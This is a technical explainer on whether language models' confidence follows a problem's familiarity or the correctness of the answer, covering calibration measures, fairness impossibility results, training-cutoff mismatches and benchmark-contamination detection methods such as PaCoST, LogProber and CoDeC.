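# Whether a language model's confidence follows the familiarity of a problem or the correctness of its solution

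## What does it mean to say that confidence follows familiarity?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. It can then answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. It can also give a number for how likely its answer is to be right, which researchers call the model's confidence. People who build systems on top of language models use this number to decide which answers to accept, check or discard, so it matters what raises or lowers it.

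Take two problems that one model solves correctly. One is the sixth problem of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that whenever ab + 1 divides a² + b², for positive whole numbers a and b, the quotient is a perfect square. Solutions to it fill textbooks and web forums, and the model has almost certainly met several. The other is a problem that a contest committee wrote last week. Should the two answers get the same confidence? If confidence follows correctness, they should come out about equal. If it follows familiarity, the olympiad answer gets the higher number because the model knows the problem, whatever the merits of the two solutions. (Some discount on the new problem may be fair, since models may fail on new problems more often, but that is a separate, statistical question.)

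A problem is familiar if it or a close variant appeared in the model's training data, and new otherwise.

### Four measures of confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in four ways, since no single number inside the model represents it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes all four. Suppose someone asks a model for the smallest prime number above 1,000 and it correctly answers 1,009.

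Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when asked how certain it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, gives the model the question and its own full response, and asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The model might write 95.

P(True) starts from a similar request, but the model must judge its answer "true" or "false". The experimenter ignores the model's choice and records the probability it gave to "true", such as 0.99.

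An experimenter can measure confidence from token probabilities without asking the model a second question. Before a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate. If the answer 1009 consists of the tokens "100" and "9", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses this mean so that the score does not depend on an answer's length.

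To measure sampling agreement, the experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and calculates the share of attempts that give the same answer. If seven out of ten attempts give 1009, the agreement is 0.7.

So one correct answer can have a confidence of 0.95, 0.99, 0.6 or 0.7, depending on how it is measured. These figures are invented, but real measurements differ at least as much. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured each answer's token probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping its stated confidence fixed. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which appeared better calibrated, stated confidence or token probability.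 Such differences in the preceding text may partly explain why earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions.

Each measure can also miss differences in confidence in its own way. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 75% of stated scores on a 0-to-100 scale fell on three values. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on long scientific answers, many models gave a P(True) near 1.0 whether or not the answer was right. A measure stuck at the top of its scale cannot show a difference between familiar and new problems, so finding no difference with it is weak evidence that none exists.

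Sampling agreement fails differently, because a model can repeat a mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two model families' answers to 100 general-knowledge questions with three further attempts at each question. All three further attempts repeated four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The problem is worse on harder material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 attempts per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding lists a memorised rule of thumb, shared misconceptions and a preference for certain answer positions among the possible causes, but did not measure how familiar the questions were.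 Familiarity might matter here in particular, because a model that has learned an answer by heart will tend to produce it every time.

One small result suggests that stated confidence follows familiarity. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers in two accepted spellings, and the models stated 0.114 more confidence on average in the question set's standard spelling than in the alternative. The standard spelling was also much closer to what the models write unprompted. Both spellings were correct answers to the same question, so neither the question nor correctness can explain the difference. However, it is unknown how often each spelling occurs in the training data.

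### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence mainly by its calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

For example, a model might give twenty answers, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.6. Seven of the first ten are right, and five of the second ten are right.

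Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is ½ × |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. With seven right and three wrong answers at 0.9, and five right and five wrong at 0.6, the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.255.

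The usual statistic for discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs and equal confidence in 46, which gives (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.60. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

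Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that gives every one of these answers 0.6, when 12 of 20 are right, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score of 0.24 is slightly better than before, though its confidence is no help in picking out the right answers. Liu and colleagues point out that ECE and the Brier score mix the average level of confidence with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task itself.

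Reported values vary widely. Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence on the general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for sampling agreement. Ding computed an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1's sampling agreement on the science questions. None of these numbers directly shows whether confidence follows familiarity, because each combines answers to familiar and new problems.

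### Four cases and two claims

To measure how familiarity affects confidence, answers have to be grouped both by whether the problem is familiar or new and by whether the answer is right or wrong. People often confuse the claim that models are underconfident in correct answers to new problems with the claim that they are overconfident in wrong answers to familiar-looking ones. An example of the second is a model that is given a famous riddle with one detail changed and confidently gives the answer to the original.

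The familiarity gap measures the effect behind the first claim. It is the average confidence in correct answers to familiar problems minus the average confidence in correct answers to new ones, with confidence measured the same way for both. The table gives average confidence in each case for four invented models.

| What confidence follows | Familiar, right | Familiar, wrong | New, right | New, wrong | Familiarity gap |
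|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Familiarity only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correctness, but low for correct new answers | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correctness, but high for wrong familiar answers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |

Only one of the claims holds in each of the bottom two rows, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. The models in these rows also lead users to different mistakes. Suppose a user accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.7, and every answer has the average confidence shown in its cell. With the model in the third row, the user rejects every correct answer to a new problem. With the model in the fourth row, the user accepts every correct answer, but also every wrong answer to a familiar problem.

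AUROC would not reveal either fault. It is perfect in both rows because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Researchers have to compute the familiarity gap separately, because neither ECE nor AUROC on old and new questions measures it.

The words "too little" also need a standard, since a gap above zero shows a difference and not yet a mistake.

### What can stand in for a new problem?

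Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely look up whether a problem was in it. Researchers instead use problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff, altered versions of known problems, and unpublished problems as stand-ins for new ones.

The most common approach is to judge familiarity by a problem's date. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event, before any developer could plausibly have trained on them. They still found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, already online. These were mostly easier problems, and the researchers judged the effect on overall scores to be slight. The effect on a familiarity gap may not be slight. If the true gap is 0.30, as in the third row of the table, and 8 of 30 supposedly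 new problems are familiar, the average confidence in the "new" set rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and the measured gap shrinks to 0.22.

Most studies cannot test a model within days of a problem's release, so they have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, which is a poor guide to what the model has seen. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles and looked for the month whose text each model predicted best, which they call the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff in 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers attribute such mismatches to the many old pages in new web crawls and to deduplication filters that miss near-copies.

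*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 to look for dates at which a model's answers suddenly get worse. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the training cutoff of its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's answers get worse in September 2023, and it outputs September 2021 when asked for its cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has an official cutoff of January 2025, and its answers get worse twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Refusals to answer account for part of each decline, so the declines don't only reflect what was in the training data. Still, an event from the middle of 2024 may be barely familiar to Claude Sonnet 4 even though it happened before the official cutoff.

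The opposite error, in which a model has seen material from after its official cutoff, is more dangerous for a test of novelty because familiar material can pass as new. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that developers give cutoffs to warn users about stale knowledge, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. In their example, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of anything later. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and city of a November 15 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The researchers could not confirm a leak, since the press had discussed the visit in October and the model may have guessed. They suggest that a buffer of a few months after the official cutoff may be enough in practice. They add that the model's release date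 is a firmer limit, unless the developer later updates the standing instructions that the model receives with every question.

Partial exposure to an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as a pull of the forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a model without the leak would give a probability of 0.4 to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09. Knowing the outcome would cut it to 0, so the halfway pull gives three quarters of that improvement.

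Correct dates would not settle the question either, because older and newer material differ in more than the model's exposure to them. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions that all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier half of the questions, although the models could not have seen the outcome of any of them. Their explanation is that a model legitimately has more information about the months near its cutoff. They measured forecast accuracy, not confidence in correct answers, but any comparison of old and recent material has the same problem.

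Altering a known problem avoids relying on dates. The alteration may change only the wording, or it may change the answer or the method. These are different tests, because what the model remembers still helps when only the wording changes but misleads it when the answer changes. Either way, the problem is not fully new, since it is a close variant of the original. Balunovic and colleagues make much the same objection, that altered problems call for the same patterns of reasoning as the originals. Altered problems are much better suited to testing the claim about wrong answers to familiar-looking problems than to testing the familiarity gap.

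The remaining option is to use unpublished problems, but secrecy has practical drawbacks. For example, outsiders cannot check the results, and Balunovic and colleagues note that the owners of some private tests have given access only to certain organisations. Secrecy also protects only the text of a problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

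They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. They did not record confidence, but if practice on some puzzles makes others of the same kind easier to solve, it may also make them familiar. A secret problem of a common type would then be new only in its wording.

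## When is lower confidence on new problems a mistake?

A model that fails more often on new problems should be less confident in its answers to them, including the answers that happen to be right, because it can't identify which ones those are. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore usually have a familiarity gap, so the gap alone doesn't show a bias.

### A gap without a bias

Suppose a model answers 700 familiar problems and 700 new ones, each with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.2. It is calibrated within each group, meaning that 90% of its answers at 0.9 and 20% of its answers at 0.2 are right. Overall, it gets 80% of the familiar problems and 30% of the new ones right.

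These figures determine the share of answers at each confidence level. If w is the share with confidence 0.9, then for familiar problems 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.8, so w = 6/7. For new problems, the right-hand side is 0.3, so w = 1/7.

| Problems | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Familiar | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| New | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
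| New | 0.2 | 600 | 120 | 480 |

The average confidence in right answers is (540 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2) / 560 = 0.875 for familiar problems and (90 × 0.9 + 120 × 0.2) / 210 = 0.50 for new ones. The familiarity gap is 0.375, even though answers with the same confidence are equally likely to be right in both groups. The average for new problems is lower because most answers to them have a confidence of 0.2, and the fifth of those that are right count towards the average.

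The same thing happens with any calibrated score. Within one group of problems, let S be the confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let m be the group's accuracy and v the variance of S. The average confidence in right answers is

E[S | Y = 1] = E[S × Y] / m.

Calibration means that a share s of the answers with confidence s is right. Those answers therefore contribute s × s to the average of S × Y, which makes E[S × Y] equal to E[S²]. Calibration also makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy, m. A mean square is always the squared mean plus the variance, so E[S²] = m² + v, and

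E[S | Y = 1] = (m² + v) / m = m + v/m.

In the example, v is 0.06 in both groups. The formula gives an average confidence in right answers of 0.8 + 0.06/0.8 = 0.875 for familiar problems and 0.3 + 0.06/0.3 = 0.50 for new ones. This average depends on how often the model is right and how much its confidence varies. If the model gave every answer to a new problem a confidence of 0.3, v would be zero and its average confidence in right answers would also be 0.3. The same steps give an average confidence in wrong answers of m − v/(1 − m), which is 0.50 for familiar problems and 0.21 for new ones.

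Real models are at best roughly calibrated. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows, as a step in a proof, that if the expected calibration error is δ, the average confidence in right answers can differ from E[S²]/m by at most δ/m, where S is the model's confidence and m is its accuracy. With an error of 0.05, that limit is about 0.06 at 80% accuracy but 0.17 at 30%. Small calibration errors can therefore change the gap considerably when the new problems are hard.

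### Which conditions conflict

Pleiss and colleagues studied fairness in risk scores, where the same statistical problem had caused a public dispute. Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both findings can be true, just as a model can be calibrated on both familiar and new problems and still be less confident in its correct solutions to the new ones.

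Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved exactly when such conditions conflict. Applied to confidence, their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average confidence in right answers across groups, and the same for wrong answers. All three can hold only if both groups have the same accuracy or prediction is perfect, with every right answer given confidence 1 and every wrong answer 0.

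The proof is short. Let y be the average confidence in right answers and x the average confidence in wrong ones. Calibration makes a group's average confidence equal to its accuracy, so

(1 − m)x + my = m.

For each value of m, this is a straight line in x and y. If both groups have the same x and y, that point must lie on both lines. When the groups' accuracies differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his coauthors also proved an approximate version, so allowing small violations of the conditions doesn't remove the conflict.

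In the earlier table, the invented model whose confidence followed only correctness had an average confidence of 0.90 in right answers and 0.40 in wrong ones, for both familiar and new problems. According to the equation, it can be calibrated only if it gets 80% of each group right. The model with averages of 0.60 and 0.40 on new problems, and a gap of 0.30, can be perfectly calibrated if it gets 80% of familiar problems and 50% of new ones right. So if new problems are harder for a model, confidence that appears to follow correctness alone is miscalibrated on at least one of the two groups.

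The conflict is weaker if only the right answers have to get equal confidence. Pleiss and colleagues showed that a calibrated model can meet one such constraint, but not two different ones unless its predictions are perfect. For a calibrated model to have no familiarity gap, its confidence has to separate right from wrong answers better on new problems than on familiar ones. Suppose the model in the example gave a confidence of 0.875 to 240 of its answers to new problems, 210 of them right, and a confidence of 0 to the other 460, all wrong. It would still be calibrated and still get 30% of the new problems right, but its average confidence in right answers would now be 0.875 on both new and familiar problems. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers would be 0.82 on new problems and 0.375 on familiar ones. Its average confidence in wrong answers would be 0.05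 on new problems and 0.50 on familiar ones, which is further apart than before. Pleiss and colleagues saw the same side effect when they predicted people's incomes, where equalising the scores of high-earning men and women widened the difference between low-earning men and women.

Few models are likely to discriminate so much better on new problems. The alternative is to make confidence on familiar problems less informative, which Pleiss and colleagues do by replacing randomly chosen scores with the group's average. They find this method unsatisfactory because it makes one group's scores worse and picks the affected cases by chance. It also wouldn't close the gap in the example. Replacing every familiar score with 0.8 lowers the average for right answers from 0.875 to 0.8, which is still well above the 0.50 for right answers to new problems. Calibrated scores can't lower that average any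 further, because v/m is never negative.

These results are about average confidence, but a user who only accepts or rejects answers may care more about error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derived the conditions under which calibrated scores can give two groups equal error rates at one shared threshold. Their method equalized error rates between groups for COMPAS scores while keeping the scores calibrated. So two groups of problems can sometimes have the same rate of wrongly rejected answers even when their average confidence can't be equal.

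### Three tests of a real bias

The most direct test compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on new problems alone. For answers given a confidence near 0.2, the low confidence is justified if 20% are right, but the model is underconfident if 35% are. This test avoids the mistake in the example because it groups answers by confidence rather than by whether they were right.

A model that is overconfident everywhere can pass this test and still be biased. Suppose that when its confidence is 0.7, 60% of its answers to new problems are right, but only 40% of its answers to familiar ones. The model isn't underconfident on new problems, but anyone who ranks answers by its confidence will rank the answers to new problems too low. Comparing the two groups' accuracy at equal confidence would reveal this bias. COMPAS risk scores fail this kind of comparison between men and women. *The Measure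 and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in one Florida county, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score.

Researchers have made similar checks on language models, though for groups other than old and new problems. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers eight model families and over 100 languages, reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. A single calibration figure for all languages would hide these differences, and a single figure for old and new problems combined could similarly hide a bias.

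This test can give misleading results for two practical reasons. First, new problems are scarce, so luck can distort the results. If 20 answers each have a 20% chance of being right, seven or more will be right about 9% of the time. Second, a wide confidence band can hide differences in confidence. In a band from 0.5 to 1, answers to familiar problems might average 0.9 confidence and answers to new ones 0.6, so a smaller share of the new ones would be right even with perfect calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem with risk scores reported as "low", "medium" or "high". Researchers should compare accuracy with average confidence in the band, separately for each group.

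Underconfidence on new problems is a mistake whatever the cause, but the cause may not be novelty, since new problems may also be harder, longer or on different subjects. The second test therefore looks for a gap between familiar and new problems of equal difficulty. Matching of this kind is established in the fairness literature. Beigang (2023) argues for it on conceptual grounds in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues explain in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* that comparing groups with similar characteristics should reduce the conflict between fairness measures.

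Matching two groups of problems on accuracy alone isn't enough. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives a counterexample. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the label serves as the prediction. Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, and the predictions are as good as they could be. But the people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.6875 in room A and 0.52 in room B, because the scores vary more in room A, which makes v/m larger there. Problems should therefore be matched one by one, or at least so that the two groups have a similar mix of easy and hard ones.

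The comparison also depends on whose failure rate researchers use to match familiar and new problems for difficulty. If they use people's failure rate, the model may still do better on the familiar problem because it remembers something useful, so part of the gap in confidence is justified. If they use other models' failure rate, those models may also have seen the familiar problem, which makes it look easier than it is. Matching on the model's own success rate, estimated from repeated attempts at each problem, avoids both issues.

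The third test compares confidence on the same problem between a version of a model that has seen it and one that hasn't. This requires training at least two versions, but it removes every difference between the problems. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers added four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, to a model's further training data and held back another 200. In separate versions, the added material was the exact text, a paraphrase, the text with its words shuffled, or only the answers and explanations. The experiment tested whether an audit could detect the exposure and did not measure confidence. Adding that measurement could show which kind of exposure raises confidence. The original model may already have seen some of the questions, so the design measures the effect of additional exposure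 and not of complete novelty.

Higher confidence in seen problems may be justified, because exposure also makes a model better at them. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 unrelated examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 unrelated examples and three copies of the tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that this benefit can change during training. Performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose with the number of copies in the initial training data. Later fine-tuning on examples improved results for lightly exposed models but worsened them for heavily exposed ones.

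So the comparison has to include accuracy, measured on the same versions of the model as confidence. Suppose exposure raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and average confidence over all answers from 0.50 to 0.80. Then 0.10 of the increase in confidence matches the gain in accuracy, and the other 0.20 is overconfidence. Comparing only the right answers would reintroduce the selection effect described at the start, because the model gets more of the seen problems right.

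Evidence of a bias would be most convincing if it appeared in both the within-group and the seen-and-unseen comparison, because the first tests whether confidence on new problems is wrong and the second tests whether exposure is responsible. Matching problems by difficulty takes less compute than training new models, but it can only control for measured differences.

### The cost to each correct new answer

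One might object that calibration is the wrong standard, because a correct proof of a new theorem is still correct even if the model's other attempts at new theorems usually fail. In the example, the lower confidence is fair to the new answers as a group, but the 210 correct ones get less confidence than they deserve. Kleinberg and colleagues give much the same reason for wanting equal average scores, which is that people who behave alike should be treated alike, whichever group they belong to.

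Philosophers have disputed this account of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive or false negative rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. This dispute matters less for language models, since a proof has no right to fair treatment. But when a model has low confidence in a correct proof, people who could have used the result lose out, even if nobody has made a mistake.

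Raising the model's confidence is a poor remedy, though. To close the gap in the example by changing only the lower level, the 600 new answers at 0.2 would need a confidence of about 0.86. The user would then be told to trust all 600, with no way to distinguish the 480 wrong answers from the 120 right ones.

It is better to keep the confidence accurate and change how people use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold for a decision from its possible gains and losses. If using a right answer gains G and using a wrong one loses L, an answer is worth using when its chance of being right is at least L / (G + L). The threshold is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, but it falls to 0.1 if the gain from a right answer to a new problem is nine times the loss from a wrong one. Low confidence can then be a reason to check an answer carefully rather than discard it.

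The objection does expose a weakness of calibration, because a calibrated score can ignore useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that judges loan applicants only by their zip code. Its risk scores can be calibrated for both black and white applicants, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people in neighbourhoods where many others default. Similarly, a model that gave every answer to a new problem a confidence of 0.3, because 30% of those answers are right, would pass the within-group test even if checking each solution could have separated most of the right answers from the wrong ones.

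Testing calibration in smaller groups can uncover this. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, to language models. It cites earlier theoretical work showing that, with a suitable choice of groups, this brings a predictor close to the best possible one. For new problems, one could divide the answers given with a confidence of 0.3 by whether repeated attempts agree, or by whether a separate check finds an error. If one part is right 70% of the time and the other 10%, the model's confidence is too low for the first part, even though it matches the accuracy of all these answers combined.

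## Does having seen a problem raise a model's confidence in its answer?

When researchers put test questions into a model's training data, its confidence on those questions usually rises. Its confidence can also rise on similar, unseen questions. At least part of the rise is justified, because accuracy rises too. Most of these experiments come from research on contamination, which aims to detect whether a model has trained on a public test. The researchers used confidence as a sign of exposure and had little reason to check whether the confidence was justified.

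### Seen questions and their paraphrases

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, compare a model's confidence on each test question with its confidence on a paraphrase of that question. They assume that a model is more confident when a question uses the wording it was trained on.

Another language model, Llama-2-Chat-7B, first rephrases each question without changing the correct answer. The tested model then answers both versions, and the researchers use P(True) to measure its confidence in each answer. They chose P(True) because token probabilities are unnaturally high and the confidence a model states takes only a few distinct values.

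The last step is a paired t-test. Each question gives a difference d, which is P(True) for the original minus P(True) for the paraphrase. If n questions have a mean difference d̄ with standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n).

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this large if the wording made no difference on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect contamination when the p-value is below 0.05. The test compares each question with its own paraphrase, so differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the result, as long as the paraphrases are as hard as the originals.

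To check the method, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They left 400 other WMDP questions, the "clean" ones, out of the training data. WMDP was released after both models, so the original versions could not have been trained on it. The table gives the p-values.

| Questions | Version of the model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
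|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trained | Fine-tuned | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 trained | Original | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 400 clean | Fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 400 clean | Original | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The result was significant only for the fine-tuned models on questions they had been trained on. For Llama, this held across five random seeds and when Mistral wrote the paraphrases instead. For both models, it held with samples of only 100 questions.

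The p-values are tiny partly because there are so many questions. With 1,000 pairs, a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a t of about 5.3, so the mean difference was 5.3/√1000, or about a sixth, of the standard deviation of the differences. For Mistral it was about a ninth. The original wording therefore raised confidence only slightly relative to how much the difference varied between questions.

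Comparing a trained question with its paraphrase also doesn't measure the familiarity gap, because the two are so similar that both are familiar. If fine-tuning raised confidence equally in both, the difference between them would be zero and the test would show no effect. Comparing P(True) for the same question before and after fine-tuning would capture the whole rise.

In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's own answer with the correct one and asked again whether it was right. Fine-tuned Mistral was still significantly more confident with the original wording (p = 0.02), but fine-tuned Llama was not. They attribute this to a contaminated model doing about as well on paraphrases as on the originals. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small difference, but Llama's higher P(True) on its own answers may come from answering the original wording correctly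 more often, or from more confidence in wrong answers, rather than from more confidence in correct ones.

### Sensitivity to wording without contamination

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to ten open models and six popular tests. In 24 of the 60 combinations, the model was significantly more confident on the original questions. Chance alone would produce about three such results. Nine of the ten models had at least two.

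Contamination is one explanation, but models are sensitive to wording anyway. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They switched off random sampling so that only the wording could change an answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, even though many individual answers changed. For example, GPT-4o solved 79.2% of the competition problems from MATH-500 both in the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings. But almost 10% of the problems changed between right and wrong, half in each direction.

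If models only remembered the published wording, paraphrasing would mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may just be sensitivity to wording.

Their results don't rule out contamination either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models were on average 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate across the paraphrases than on the original wording. Memorising the original wording could cause this consistent drop, but so could faulty paraphrases, since human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined.

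The objection is much stronger against the results for public tests than against the controlled experiment, where the clean questions were rephrased in the same way and neither model became significantly less confident on them. The public tests have no such comparison, because nobody has a version of each model that is known not to have seen them. Faghih and colleagues measured correctness, not confidence, so it is unknown whether confidence changes as erratically as correctness does.

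### Knowing the question and knowing the answer

A model can be very confident in an answer it has worked out rather than remembered. In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) give the example of asking for the next character in a long string that repeats "178". Many models give the right digit a probability close to 1, although this exact question is very unlikely to have been in their training data.

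LogProber therefore measures how well a model predicts the question. A model that has memorised a text may give the first few words a low probability, but it predicts the rest almost perfectly once those words identify the text. The opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy* shows this pattern, whereas the model continues to predict poorly throughout a reworded line with the same meaning. LogProber turns the pattern into a score, and a score below 1 suggests the model has seen the question.

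Yax and colleagues tried LogProber on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven famous puzzles. One asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more. For an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average LogProber score was −0.40 on the famous puzzles and 2.64 on seven newer ones with the same structure but different objects and numbers. LogProber thus detects familiar wording and can miss a familiar problem whose details have changed.

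The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the newer puzzles, showing it each one 30 times. They varied which part of the text the model learned to predict.

| What the model learned to predict | Does LogProber detect the question? | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | High |
| Answer only, with the question as input | No | High |
| Question only | Yes | No increase |

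Zhang and colleagues mainly used the method in the second row, so their models became more confident on the trained wording without learning to predict the questions. When they trained Llama on both parts instead, the p-value fell further, to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The case in the third row would make a useful test of bias, because the model becomes familiar with the question without getting better at answering it. Any resulting rise in its confidence would be unjustified, unless the model had been underconfident before. Yax and colleagues recorded accuracy but not confidence in the answers, and seven puzzles would be too few to measure a small effect. Repeating the experiment with several hundred questions, using P(True) to measure confidence, would take fairly little compute.

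They also showed why sampling agreement can fail to reveal exposure. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 100 copies of each. CDD, an earlier detector that treats very similar repeated answers as a sign of contamination, flagged the trained questions. But it also flagged questions the researchers had held back, and did the same for a control model that had trained on neither set. The model was already so consistent on MMLU that its agreement could hardly rise any further. CDD did better on programming tasks, where the model's answers varied more. (Qwen2.5 is newer than MMLU, so the control model may have seen some of the questions before the experiment.)

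### Familiarity with a kind of text

Exposure can also affect confidence on items the model has not seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) helps to show this with a method called CoDeC. The method calculates the average log-probability of each dataset item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose average falls with the added item.

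The added example usually raises the probability on unseen data, because it shows the model what such texts look like. On memorised data, the probability often falls, because the model has already learned the style and the example can disrupt the memorised sequence. Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

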